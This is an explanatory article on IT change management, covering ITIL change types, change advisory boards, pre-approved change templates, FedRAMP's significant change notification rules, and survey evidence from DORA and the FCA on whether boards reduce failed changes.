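# Pre-approved standard changes and change advisory boards in IT change management

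## What are standard, normal and emergency changes, and who approves them?

IT change management is the practice of changing computer services without breaking them. It covers who may make a change, what they check beforehand, and how they undo one that goes wrong. It applies to production systems, which are systems in live use by customers or staff, such as a shop's checkout page or a firm's payroll. Organisations commonly sort changes to these systems into three types. A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood and documented kind of change that the organisation approves in advance, so nobody has to approve it each time. A normal change needs individual assessment and approval before anyone makes it. An emergency change must happen at once, so it gets a shortened approval and a review afterwards.

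AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes the official guidance, which defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, even indirectly. Installing a new server is a change, and so is editing one line in a firewall's rules.

Changes cause incidents (unplanned interruptions to a service, or drops in its quality) largely because the parts of a production system depend on one another. *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition*, a handbook from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) since superseded by a 4th edition (2026), describes how this happens with software patches. A patch often alters system libraries that many programs share, its documentation may be thin, and even if it installs without error, it can leave a server unable to do its job. Testing catches some of these problems, but only to the extent that the test system resembles the live one, so the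 handbook recommends making the two as nearly identical as possible in hardware, software versions and patches. Avoiding changes is also risky. The IIA recounts that a failure to patch one critical system at the credit bureau Equifax led to the exposure of personal data on 148 million consumers.

Before a change goes ahead, somebody records it in a "request for change". Microsoft's *Change and Configuration SMF Overview* (2008) lists what the request should include: a description, the components affected, the business need, the cost, the risk, the people and time required, and the state of the approval. Atlassian's *What is IT change management*, a guide from a software vendor, adds a timeline, the tests to run and a way of reversing the change, known as a backout plan. In the IIA's ten-step outline, the engineer checks the finished change at the ninth step and backs it out if it has failed.

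The record also helps engineers find out what changed before a service failed. Microsoft therefore advises recording the configuration before and after every change, so that engineers have a known state to compare with and, if necessary, restore. Small teams can find this process burdensome. Alstrom (2026), in *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement*, observes that many of them fall back on ad hoc decisions, and proposes that they let an AI tool draft the risk questions and the backout plan and then correct the draft. The article's success story is imagined, so it illustrates the proposal but is not evidence that it works.

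### ITIL and its versions

The three types come from ITIL (formerly the Information Technology Infrastructure Library), a body of guidance on running IT services. A British government agency began it in the 1980s, and the company PeopleCert now owns it. ITIL is advisory, and its certificates go to individuals rather than organisations, but its terms now appear in the software that organisations use to log changes. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2025), the documentation for one such product, attributes the three types to ITIL and describes a separate workflow for each.

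ITIL used the name "change management" through its third version. The first ITIL 4 book, published in February 2019, changed it to "change control". Within months, Axelos, the company then in charge of ITIL, replaced that with "change enablement". Anand (2019), writing for Axelos, explained that readers around the world had taken "change control" to mean controlling changes or teams, when the writers had meant controlling the rate of changes. Karu (2023), a member of the team that revised the ITIL practices, says the new name was chosen because people had come to see change management as a brake. Many practitioners, including Atlassian, still say "change management".

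ITIL Version 5, which PeopleCert announced in January 2026, keeps the name "change enablement" and nearly everything else about the practice. The glossary entry reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* describes it in the same words that Atlassian quotes from ITIL 4. The work is to assess risks, authorise changes and manage a schedule in order to maximise the number of successful changes. The detailed rules are in separate practice guides, as Jouravlev and Griffith point out in *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*. Those guides were still the ITIL 4 texts when Version 5 came out. In ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, Roman Jouravlev, who manages ITIL's development, promised updates in the second half of 2026, with new terminology throughout and, in selected guides, some material on products and established uses of AI.

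It is harder to establish whether the revised guide to change enablement is out, because PeopleCert reserves the guides for paying members and people on its courses. PeopleCert's undated page *Have questions about the new ITIL?* describes the exam for the module that contains change enablement as not yet final. It also says that the practices "will remain largely the same", and none of the revisions it describes affects the three types. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement* lists the same three types under Version 5, but the site is unofficial and names no author, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

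### How the types differ

Atlassian's examples of standard changes are adding storage, creating a new database instance, and replacing a failing router with an identical working one. Such changes need no fresh approval each time, on the reasoning that the procedure has already been through risk assessment and a second assessment would find nothing new. A change template defines what counts as the same procedure by setting out its steps, limits and checks. In 2008 Microsoft held that standard changes should ideally make up 80 per cent or more of all changes to running services, and it treated that share as a sign of maturity.

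Normal changes are those that are neither standard nor emergency, so they vary widely. Moving to a new data centre is a normal change, and so is a small website alteration that has no template. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide for its staff, therefore calls for assessment in proportion to the risk. ServiceNow distinguishes emergencies in which the service has already been harmed from those in which it soon will be unless someone acts.

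A change's type depends on circumstances as much as on the technical work. Guides classify security patches differently, for example. Atlassian uses a security patch as an example of an emergency change, Microsoft lists patch management among standard changes, and the IIA would have a new patch wait for evaluation and testing like any other planned work. All three can be right, because a monthly patch that the team has installed many times is routine, while a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using is an emergency.

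Some organisations use more than three categories. The IIA also lists "blanket" changes, where a single master ticket covers, say, a month of firewall rule updates, and "bot-driven" changes, where a tool moves new software from one environment to the next with no further human step. Both fit within the ITIL scheme as ways to handle pre-approved work, but one approval can then cover many individual changes.

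### The change authority, the CAB and the schedule

The change authority is the person, group or system that approves a change. Under ITIL 4, an organisation assigns this role according to the type of change and its likely impact. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* mentions delegated teams, peer review, business managers where the risk is high, and automated approval in a deployment pipeline, which is the chain of programs that builds, tests and installs new code. For automated approval, people set conditions beforehand, for example that all tests pass and a second programmer has read the code, and the pipeline installs the change only if those conditions are met. For a standard change, the authority approves the kind of change once, and individual changes of that kind need no further approval.

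The best-known authority is the change advisory board (CAB), a group that meets to assess proposed changes and advise on or approve them. Microsoft describes it as a cross-functional group that weighs business need, priority, cost against benefit, and effects on other systems. The reason for having a board is to bring together people with different knowledge, since a database engineer, for example, may not know that the accounts department closes its books on the last night of the month.

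A CAB is formally an advisory body. Karu complains that organisations "often sadly and wrongly" turned it into a change *approval* board, and ITSM.tools lists the idea that every change must go before the CAB among the most common misreadings of ITIL v3. Some processes still give the board approval power. The IIA's ten-step outline has a "change approval board" authorise changes, and ServiceNow's documented workflow for normal changes has two levels of approval, including the CAB's. Atlassian, however, reports that many teams now keep the board for the riskiest changes and leave low-risk normal ones to peer review or automated checks. An outsider who knows that an organisation follows ITIL therefore still knows little about who approves its changes. The ITIL definitions also don't show whether boards reduce the number of failed changes, which has to be judged from evidence.

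Under any of these arrangements, auditors look for segregation of duties, meaning that nobody both makes and approves the same change. If a team is too small for this, the IIA accepts monitoring that would detect a bad or unapproved change afterwards.

The change schedule is the calendar of approved changes and their planned dates. Its main use is to prevent conflicts between changes that are harmless separately but can do damage together, such as one team restarting a network switch while another is copying a database across it. Reviewers can also see what a new proposal would conflict with. Organisations usually mark maintenance windows, when users expect some disruption, and blackout periods, when normal changes should not happen. However, many vendors now push patches to their customers' systems automatically, and the IIA warns that these can arrive outside the schedule.

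### The emergency route

An emergency change usually begins when an on-call engineer has found a likely fix and needs permission to apply it. The engineer contacts whoever approves emergency changes, often a few CAB members available at any hour. The third version of ITIL called this smaller group the emergency CAB. In the workflow that ServiceNow documents, the request skips group and peer review and goes straight to the CAB's approvers. The assessment is limited to what people can settle by phone, namely whether the fix could make matters worse and how to reverse it if it does. Long tests and the full written assessment have to wait.

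The engineer then makes the change and records what was done and when. If the service is already down, the engineer may repair it before anyone files a request, and ServiceNow allows for such retroactive cases. If someone alters a component outside the plan, ServiceNow opens an "unauthorized change request" and sends it for approval. Once the service is stable, the team completes the documentation and holds the full review that Metro State requires, where it can ask whether the fix worked and what the shortened checks missed.

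Atlassian justifies the emergency route on the grounds that a long review would be riskier than a quick repair. That holds only when delay is the greater danger, but teams that are merely late may also be tempted to use the route. If a team misses the deadline for this week's CAB meeting, a normal change would have to wait another week and undergo a colleague's critical review, while an emergency change could go live tonight. The urgency may even be real but self-inflicted, as when a team puts off an upgrade until the day before the vendor's support ends. Hurried work then gets the least checking. Metro State treats a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning, and ITIL v5 Compass suggests keeping it under 5 per cent, without saying where the figure comes from. Reviewers can catch many of these cases by asking when the team first knew that the change was needed.

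### Three changes to an online shop

Suppose a shop sells shoes from its own website and makes the following three changes in one autumn.

A website's certificate is a small file that proves the site's identity to a customer's browser. It expires after a fixed period, and browsers then warn customers away. The shop has renewed its certificate many times by the same steps, so the renewal is a standard change. Two weeks before the certificate expires, an engineer opens a record from the template, fills in the server names and the date, and adds the job to the schedule without anyone approving it. The engineer installs the new file, loads the checkout page from outside the company's network, confirms the new expiry date and closes the record. If the page fails to load, the backout plan is to restore the old certificate, which is still valid for two weeks. If the engineer had forgotten the job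 until customers began seeing warnings, the same work would have been an emergency change, and restoring the old certificate would not have helped because it would already have expired.

The shop is upgrading its database because the vendor will stop supporting the current version in six months. Orders, stock and customer accounts depend on the database, and the new version may run some queries differently, so this is a high-risk normal change. The change request lists every program that reads from the database. The team rehearses the upgrade on a copy, finds that the stock report has become very slow, and fixes it. A second engineer reviews the plan before it goes to the change advisory board, where the warehouse manager objects to the proposed night because a large delivery is due the next morning. The board approves a quieter Tuesday, well outside the change blackout before the Christmas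 sales.

The backout plan takes the most thought. Restoring the old database is easy while the shop is closed for the upgrade, but once customers have placed orders on the new version, restoring it would lose those orders. The plan therefore requires the team to either confirm that the upgrade works or reverse it by 5 a.m., and the shop stays closed until they have decided. On the night of the upgrade, the checks pass at 4 a.m. The change manager watches the error reports for a week, compares the outcome with the plan and closes the record.

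**Closing a hole under attack.** On a Saturday night, the shop's monitoring shows strangers using a flaw in the product-review feature to read customers' addresses. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning the vendor has no patch yet. For such cases, the IIA advises a quick analysis of the threat and a compensating control, a temporary measure that blocks the danger. The on-call engineer proposes switching the feature off. She phones the head of operations, who can approve emergency changes, and within minutes they agree to disable reviews to protect customers' addresses. A colleague reads the command before she runs it. The attack stops, and she records the time and the exact setting she changed.

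On Monday the team completes the record and reviews the incident. The vendor's patch arrives on Thursday. It isn't urgent because the reviews feature is off, so it can go through testing and approval as a normal change. This second request has to include turning the feature back on. If nobody writes that step down, the emergency setting stays in place and the live shop no longer matches the approved configuration.

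## How does a routine change gain pre-approval, and how can it lose it?

The shoe shop's engineer could renew the website's certificate without asking anyone because the shop had already approved that kind of change. Approving a change once for all later uses saves a lot of time, but if reviewers miss a fault in a change template, it recurs whenever somebody uses the template, possibly on hundreds of servers, whereas a fault in a normal change does its damage once. Reviewers therefore have reason to look harder at a template than at a one-off change of the same size.

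A change must also fit the template's purpose. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard*, issued in June 2026, waives approval only when authorised staff apply a procedure "for its intended and documented purpose". The university, which calls standard changes "routine changes", also requires that the procedure vary little between uses, apart from the values an engineer fills in, such as a server's name. The procedure should barely affect users and dependent systems, and its risk must be low or moderate.

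### The life of a change template

A template usually begins as a normal change that a team has to make repeatedly. The University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* requires a candidate to be approved as a normal change first. Under ServiceNow's *Propose a standard change template* (2026), an IT technician then proposes the template by filling in the default text and attaching earlier change requests as samples, which the change management team examines before it decides. The technician can also turn an existing change into a proposal, though ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022) excludes changes marked as unsuccessful.

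Organizations differ in who approves the template. In ServiceNow's default workflow, the change management group does. The University of Texas at Austin's *Change Management FAQ* sends proposals to the CAB, and once an engineer has submitted one, only a CAB approver can edit it. At EGI, which coordinates computing centres for European research, the owner of the affected service proposes the change and the CAB decides (EGI, 2022). Wayne State University's *Change Management Process* (2026) lets the people who already approve a system's normal changes establish pre-approved ones too. Virginia Tech gives the decision to the manager responsible for the system, but recommends that moderate-risk procedures also go to the CAB. An outside board is more likely to notice effects on other teams, while a manager knows the system better and has more to gain from avoiding the wait for review.

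Organisations also disagree about how much past success is enough. The University of Texas at Austin asks for success in the three most recent instances. EGI accepts a single successful change if the team expects to repeat it. ServiceNow refers to "a proven history of success" without giving a number, and Virginia Tech sets no minimum, relying on tests of the procedure and a risk questionnaire. None explains how it chose its standard. As written, the Texas rule would accept three successes on three identical servers in one afternoon, which would show little about how the procedure behaves elsewhere.

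Virginia Tech's six-question questionnaire covers how many users the change affects, what happens if it fails, how many teams take part, whether the team can test and reverse it, when it will happen, and whether it overlaps with other changes. Each answer scores from one to three, and the highest single score sets the risk, so one answer of "high" is enough to rule out pre-approval. The older *Change Management System Process Guide* (2016), from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) Technology Services, instead adds up points for eleven factors. For experience, a team that has made similar changes more than ten times gets 3 points, and a team that has made fewer than three gets 9. Good answers can therefore offset a bad one. A change that would take more than a day to reverse can still total 24 points, which VCU counts as low risk, if every other answer is favourable. Virginia Tech's method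 is safer for templates, because a change that affects few users can still be hard to reverse.

The written template has to separate what stays fixed from what may vary. Wayne State's list of things to document covers the criteria a change must meet to qualify and how staff should record, schedule, communicate, carry out and review it. Once the approvers agree, ServiceNow publishes the template in a catalogue, where any user with the right permissions can use it to open a change. The software fills in and locks the approved text, and the user adds variable data such as the planned dates.

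In ServiceNow's process, the new change goes straight to the "scheduled" stage without anyone's approval, although the service owner receives a notification. VCU's "pre-approved" changes skip only the CAB, and a designated approver still signs each one. EGI's list of standard changes likewise names who should approve each kind, "if anyone".

Virginia Tech requires a separate record for every use of a standard change, with a reference to the procedure, but leaves out the fields for the risk rating and the approver. Wayne State only "strongly" recommends logging and points out that software can do it automatically. Without these records, nobody can calculate how often a template fails or find out which servers it has been used on.

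A template's procedure can become unsafe even if nobody edits it, because the systems around it change. Virginia Tech advises periodic reassessment for this reason, and ServiceNow recommends tracking how often staff use each template and how often it fails. Under ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template* (2026), any amendment needs approval, which creates a new version of the template. To retire a template, a user gives a business justification, and once the template is inactive, nobody can open new changes from it. The change management team can also withdraw a template temporarily.

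Some of these policies define failure broadly. The University of Texas at Austin counts a change as unsuccessful if it caused an incident, missed its goal, ran past its maintenance window or departed significantly from the plan. At Virginia Tech, an unsuccessful routine change triggers a compulsory review, which should find the root cause and recommend revisions to the procedure. At VCU, the CAB and the change manager decide whether the change stays on the "whitelist" of pre-approved kinds. Neither Virginia Tech nor VCU sets a number of failures after which pre-approval lapses. This leaves room for judgement, but a template can stay in use during the investigation unless somebody suspends it.

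Small deviations can give an earlier warning. North Dakota's policy has a closing status for changes that succeeded "with exceptions", including those where the engineer had to correct a step. If several uses of one template end that way, the written procedure no longer matches the work. But under the same policy, staff may lose their right to make changes if they deviate from an approved plan, so an engineer who has read both rules and had to correct a step might reasonably record a success without exceptions.

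### A template for adding disk space

Suppose the shoe shop's engineers often have to enlarge the storage on its servers and want to stop asking for approval each time. A template for this change would belong under "Server Standard Changes" in ServiceNow's catalogue, a category that ServiceNow's *Create a standard change request from the catalog* (2026) describes as covering servers and attached storage. The servers draw their storage from one shared pool of 2,000 gigabytes (GB), and each server divides its share into volumes, which it treats as separate disks. The team writes the following template.

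| Part | Approved content | What the engineer may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and trigger | A volume is more than 80 per cent full because the data it is meant to hold has grown normally | Nothing |
| Server | Any of the twelve on an attached list, which leaves out the database server | One server from the list |
| Volume | Data and log volumes, never the one holding the operating system | One volume |
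| Amount | 10 to 100 GB | Any figure in the range |
| Shared pool | At least 20 per cent must remain free afterwards | Nothing |
| Steps | Enlarge the virtual disk, make the operating system detect the new size, extend the volume, extend the file system (the structure that keeps track of files) | Nothing |
| Time | Outside change blackouts, with a storage engineer on duty for the following hour | Date and hour |

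Before starting, the engineer confirms that last night's backup finished, notes the volume's current size, checks the pool, and finds out which folder has grown and why. The server keeps running throughout. Afterwards, the engineer confirms that the operating system reports the new size, writes and reads back a test file, and loads a page that depends on the server. They then watch the error log for fifteen minutes and enter the new size in the configuration record.

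The backout plan is harder to write than the steps. Extending a file system takes seconds, but shrinking one often means taking it offline, and some common types cannot practically be shrunk. The plan therefore depends on how far the engineer has got. If something goes wrong before the file system is extended, the engineer stops and leaves the extra space unused, which is harmless. If the file system is damaged, the team takes the application offline and restores the backup. Restoring it would lose any files written since the previous night, so under the template, the engineer must first declare an incident and call the head of operations.

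Virginia Tech's questionnaire would rate this template as moderate risk because the team can test the change but not easily reverse it. The template would therefore need the CAB's one-time approval, however often the steps have worked.

Now three requests arrive in the same week.

The first concerns a 200 GB volume of product photographs, which has been 83 per cent full since the photographer delivered the autumn range. The engineer asks for 50 GB. The server is on the list, the amount is in range, and the pool's free space will fall from 600 GB to 550 GB, or 27.5 per cent of its capacity. The growth comes from the volume's intended use. The engineer opens a change from the template, does the work that evening, and sees that the volume is now 66 per cent full.

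Then the marketing team wants 400 GB for product videos. That is four times the permitted maximum, and it would cut the pool's free space to 7.5 per cent. If the pool ran out of space, every server that uses it could fail to save data. So the engineer files a normal change, and the reviewers can ask whether the videos should go to a specialist hosting company instead. The engineer could try splitting the request into four of 100 GB, each within the size limit. This template's pool check would stop the second one, but a template that limited only the size of each increase would let all four through.

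The last request is for 50 GB on the payment server's log volume, which is 90 per cent full. It matches the template's title and steps, and every value is within its limits, but it does not fit the template's purpose. The log has grown because a fault makes the payment program write the same error thousands of times a minute, adding 2 GB an hour. The extra space would silence the alarm for about a day while the fault continued. The right response is to report an incident and repair the program. If the volume is about to fill, the on-call engineer can still add space by the emergency route and record the real reason.

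Metro State University's *Change Management* lists "a defined trigger" as an element of a standard change, and the payment log shows why one is useful. Without the words "grown normally" in the template, the engineer would not have broken any rule. Even with those words, the template works only if someone investigates the cause and reports it truthfully.

### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

A template suits an organisation that runs its own systems and knows each of its procedures. The US government also needs rules for systems that outside companies run. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies. Because those services change constantly, FedRAMP approves broad classes of change in advance, and the provider uses a written test to decide which class a change belongs to.

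FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the questions in order:

1. Is the change significant? The definition that FedRAMP uses covers changes likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Other changes fall outside the rules.
2. Would it alter the service's certification class? If so, the service needs a new assessment, and the notification rules can't be used.
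3. Is it a routine recurring change?
4. If not, is it transformative?
5. Anything left over is adaptive.

| Class | Key tests | Examples | Required notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Staff do it as part of normal duties, with no major effect on availability and no need for executive approval. Patches must be minor, without breaking changes or a major migration. | Adding or removing capacity, updating firewall rules, refreshing access tokens, routine patching | None |
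| Adaptive | It needs minimal changes to security plans, some careful planning, and verification afterwards. | A software update with known breaking changes, an unusually large feature, a like-for-like replacement of a managed database | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | It alters the service's risks or what customers must do, needs its own design work and project budget, and requires extensive updates to security assessments. | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre, replacing a critical supplier, adding an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way | Initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and final plans at least 10 before; further notices within 5 business days after finishing and after verification |

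How often a change is made matters as much as its size in this scheme. Updating firewall rules is routine, but replacing every physical firewall is not, even to fix a vulnerability, because nobody does that regularly. Adding disk space would normally count as routine capacity provisioning. Adding another model to an approved AI service is adaptive, as long as federal data doesn't reach any new service.

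In ITIL, a change that fits no template becomes a normal change and waits for approval, but under FedRAMP's rules, a change that is neither routine nor transformative goes ahead and customers learn of it afterwards. FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to fall into this class.

In an emergency, a provider may make any significant change, including a transformative one, without advance notice. It must then notify everyone concerned, supply all the usual documents and complete the appropriate assessment. FedRAMP's emergency rule itself suggests no time limit for these steps.

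These rules replace the approval process described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, which is now kept for reference only. Under that process, the provider met an official from the customer agency to agree on the change's class. For an adaptive or transformative change, the provider wrote a formal request and engaged an independent assessor, who drew up a test plan. The provider could begin only after the official had approved the request and the test plan. The assessor then tested the result, and the official could accept it or require the provider to fix it or roll it back.

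FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, a draft published for comment in April 2025, called this "a devastating bottleneck". It argued that the wait raised costs, encouraged companies to run separate versions of their services for government, and weakened security by delaying improvements, but it gave no measurements of the delay or its effects. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that any provider could opt for notification, and aimed for most providers certified under its older scheme, Rev5, to do so by the end of the year. Providers that already hold certifications must follow the new rules from January 2027, subject to grace periods.

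FedRAMP can also restrict a provider's freedom to make changes. If it puts the provider under a formal corrective action plan, it may order longer delays or require advance approval again. This is like withdrawing a failed template, except that the restriction can cover all of the provider's significant changes at once.

### Who decides which class a change belongs to?

Under the old process, an agency official had to agree that a change was routine, but now the provider decides. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, draft guidance from May 2025, called the provider "solely responsible" for choosing between classes, and the 2026 rules also make the provider responsible for the evaluation. The university schemes have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the engineer who wants to make a change usually picks the template. Segregation of duties doesn't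 fully solve this, since the engineer still decides whether a particular change falls under the template that someone else approved.

Teams have a considerable incentive to choose the lighter class. At the University of Texas at Austin, a normal change must be on the calendar for five business days, while a standard change doesn't have to be on it at all. A cloud provider must give six weeks' notice of a transformative change but only has to send a message after an adaptive one. Misclassified changes preceded large outages at the telephone companies Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia.

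Much misclassification is probably unintentional. FedRAMP's tests depend on words such as "minimal", "some" and "extensive", which two competent engineers could read differently. Templates can be just as vague. One from Wayne State covers changes with "low/medium impact" to Banner, a university administration system. The person coordinating the change selects the impact rating, and the implementer tests the result. Compared with the disk-space template, this one leaves nearly everything to the judgement of the people doing the work.

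Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Practical Guide* tells engineers to "classify changes honestly based on risk" and warns against using the routine class for one-off work. This advice helps engineers who are careless or unsure, but stronger protection requires making it harder to misclassify a change or more likely that someone will notice.

FedRAMP relies mainly on records. Providers must keep auditable evidence of how they evaluated each change, explain the chosen class in every notification, and keep twelve months of notifications available. These records can help an investigator after an incident, but they are weaker as a routine check, because a change that a provider calls routine produces no notification and FedRAMP sees the evaluation evidence only if it asks. Customers are therefore least likely to hear about the most serious mistakes, which are large changes treated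 as routine. The University of Texas at Austin has a similar gap because automated changes that meet the criteria for a standard change need not go through its change process.

The April 2025 draft had stronger safeguards. Providers were to use "the most impactful" class that likely applied, independent assessors had to report providers that misused the rules, and no transformative change could start without an assessor's agreement. None of these appears in the 2026 notification rules, which recommend but do not require an outside review before a transformative change, and only for security decisions that need human judgement. The rule to choose the heavier class in doubtful cases would have been easy to keep. It has a drawback, since Virginia Tech also lists sending low-impact changes to the CAB unnecessarily as a mistake, but an unneeded notice usually does less harm than an unannounced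 migration.

Software can take over part of the engineer's decision. ServiceNow's locked fields already stop people from rewriting approved steps in the request. For the disk-space template, a program could also reject any request for more than 100 GB or for a server off the list. *Standard Change Candidates*, documentation from the software vendor Rezolve.ai, describes a daily job that groups past changes by the similarity of their descriptions, the item changed, the team and the type of change, then uses their outcomes to suggest new templates. The same comparison could flag a change that differs from earlier uses of its template. But these checks would pass the request for the payment server's log, which has an ordinary size, an approved server and a familiar description. The program could catch it only with information about why the disk was filling.

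Sampling can find such cases because a person reads the whole record and can question the engineer. *ITS Unit*, the change standard of the University of North Carolina's IT division, makes its CAB responsible for auditing standard changes but doesn't specify how many. The number makes a large difference. Suppose engineers misclassify ten changes in a year and an auditor recognises every misclassified change they check. If the auditor checks a random 5 per cent of changes, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Checking 20 per cent raises it to about 89 per cent. An auditor can find more in the same hours by concentrating on requests close to a limit, repeated requests for the same server, and templates recently used for something new.

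Sampling finds a misclassified change only after it has been made, so it suits changes whose effects a team can repair. If a change would be hard to reverse, a second person can confirm its class before work begins. This takes a few minutes if that person only has to check whether the template applies, and it avoids restoring full approval for every routine change.

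## Do change advisory boards reduce the number of failed changes?

A normal change that goes to the CAB has to wait for a meeting, often for days, and reviewing it takes up the time of people with other work. The delay and effort are justified if the board prevents enough failures. The main surveys found no sign that it does, but their methods are too weak to show that boards have no effect. The surveys still give good reason to stop sending every change to a board. The case against a board that reviews only risky changes affecting several teams is much weaker.

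### What a board is supposed to prevent

People who defend boards usually begin with the effects of one team's work on another's. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants, points out that new tax software or an upgraded document system has "ripple effects", and recommends a board as an orderly way to look for them beforehand. Banks and insurers likewise told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, that the key risk in dangerous projects was dependence on other projects, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

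Suppose the shoe shop's payments team plans to switch to a new card processor on Tuesday night. On the same night, the network team plans to block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, which includes the old processor but not the new one. Each plan could pass a careful review within its own team, and the shop would still be unable to take card payments on Wednesday morning. Someone who sees both plans and controls the change schedule can postpone one of them.

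A board also leaves a record of its decisions. *The New Change Management*, an article from the research firm Forrester, lists an audit trail among the legitimate purposes of change management, along with coordination and lower risk. An auditor can use the board's minutes to find out who approved a past change and what they knew at the time.

Boards may even improve proposals that they barely discuss. An engineer who has to explain a backout plan to people from other departments has a good reason to write one before the meeting. This benefit is hard to measure because records of the board's decisions don't show the failures that engineers prevented while preparing.

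### The DORA surveys

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google Cloud. DevOps is a way of working in which developers and operations staff share responsibility for frequent, largely automated releases. The programme is unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law for financial firms that is also called DORA.

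Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), an early survey in the series, drew more than 9,200 responses. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), written by one of the report's co-authors, says that compared with peer review, in which a colleague checks the code, approval by an outside body such as a CAB slowed delivery considerably "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". But the researchers measured stability by how quickly teams recovered from a failure. They had dropped the change failure rate from their index because it didn't correlate with the other measures, and they found that no specific practice, including the automated testing they recommend, correlated strongly with it.

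Forsgren, Humble and Kim repeated the finding in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage quoted in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021), they report that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery but "had no correlation with change fail rate". They conclude that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Since they found no link with failures, "worse" can only refer to speed and recovery.

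The most detailed test, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, found no link between formal approval and a lower rate of failed changes. DORA used survey answers from almost 1,000 people to sort their teams into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how fast they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if a CAB or a senior manager had to approve their significant changes.

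The figure of 2.6 reflects both speed and safety. One of the four measures is the time between a programmer finishing the code and customers using it, which includes any wait for the board. A team could therefore fall into a lower group because of that wait, even if none of its changes failed.

For the failure rate alone, the survey's coarse scale is a bigger problem. Respondents chose one of six bands, the best of which was 0 to 15 per cent. A team that cut its failure rate from 12 per cent to 3 per cent would have given the same answer before and after. The typical answer in three of DORA's four groups was in the best band, so the survey separated very bad teams from the rest but not good teams from excellent ones.

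It is also unclear whether boards cause failed changes or failed changes lead organisations to set up boards, because DORA surveyed everyone only once. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, and warns that this makes matters worse. But if organisations with more failures add boards, the survey will show a correlation between the two even where boards do no harm. Company size could also contribute to the correlation. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy processes and partly to systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Those dependencies would cause failures with or without a board, and they are also a reason to set one up.

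DORA found respondents through mailing lists, social media and their colleagues, and acknowledges that the sample probably leaves out organisations unfamiliar with DevOps. Its stated 3 per cent margin of error assumes a random sample, which this was not. The text also contradicts itself about earlier research. One sentence describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that it went with fewer failures, but the next paragraph says that the research found no such benefit. The first statement is probably a slip, given the argument around it.

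DORA tested one way in which boards might cause failures. It hypothesized that extra approvals slow teams down, which leads them to group their work into larger, less frequent releases that fail more often. The data were consistent with this, though the problem of timing applies here too.

Later work has added little on failure rates. DORA's guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. Octopus Deploy has studied approval in regulated organisations, but the patterns it reports concern delivery speed. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, based on a separate survey, found that change management was most effective at firms with more automation and less manual approval. According to Perforce's *2020 State of DevOps Report Finds Link*, firms with highly "orthodox" approvals were nine times more likely to be highly inefficient. However, inefficiency means wasted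 effort, and an inefficient firm may not have more failed changes.

The 2020 survey also found a group of firms with high levels of both automation and orthodox approval. InfoQ's *2020 DevOps Report* (2020) explains that these were typically larger organisations that had automated their already mature processes. Firms can therefore use both boards and automated tests, and a survey finding that well-automated firms do well does not show that they should abolish their boards.

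### The FCA's million changes

The FCA could use records of actual changes. For the FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), it analysed changes that a sample of financial firms had made to production systems in 2019, and added questionnaires and workshops. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the main rates:

| Changes | Share that caused an incident | Incidents |
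|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 per cent | 13,767 |
| Major (high-risk or high-impact) | 3.8 per cent | About 2,600 |
| Emergency | 1.5 per cent | Not given |

The rates are approximate. The FCA describes the data as over a million changes, but 13,767 incidents at a rate of 1.6 per cent implies about 860,000. On that basis, major changes made up about 8 per cent of the total and caused 19 per cent of the incidents. Summaries of the review use both "standard" and "normal" for the less risky changes, so the figures don't show how often pre-approved changes failed.

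CABs approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected nothing all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism". *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping" and doubts the competence of some board members. It also attributes firms' confidence in their own ability to assess risk partly to response bias. Johnston, writing for Kosli, which sells software to automate such controls, calls boards "risk theatre".

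A high approval rate is weak evidence of how well a board prevents failed changes, because most proposals are sound. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes, 74 of which would cause an incident. It rejects half of those 74 and approves everything else. It has then approved 96 per cent of proposals, and 37 of the 963 approved changes, or 3.8 per cent, cause incidents. Both percentages would fit the FCA's findings, yet the board has cut the failure rate from 7.4 per cent to 3.8 per cent. A board that approved 96 per cent of proposals at random would prevent almost none of the incidents.

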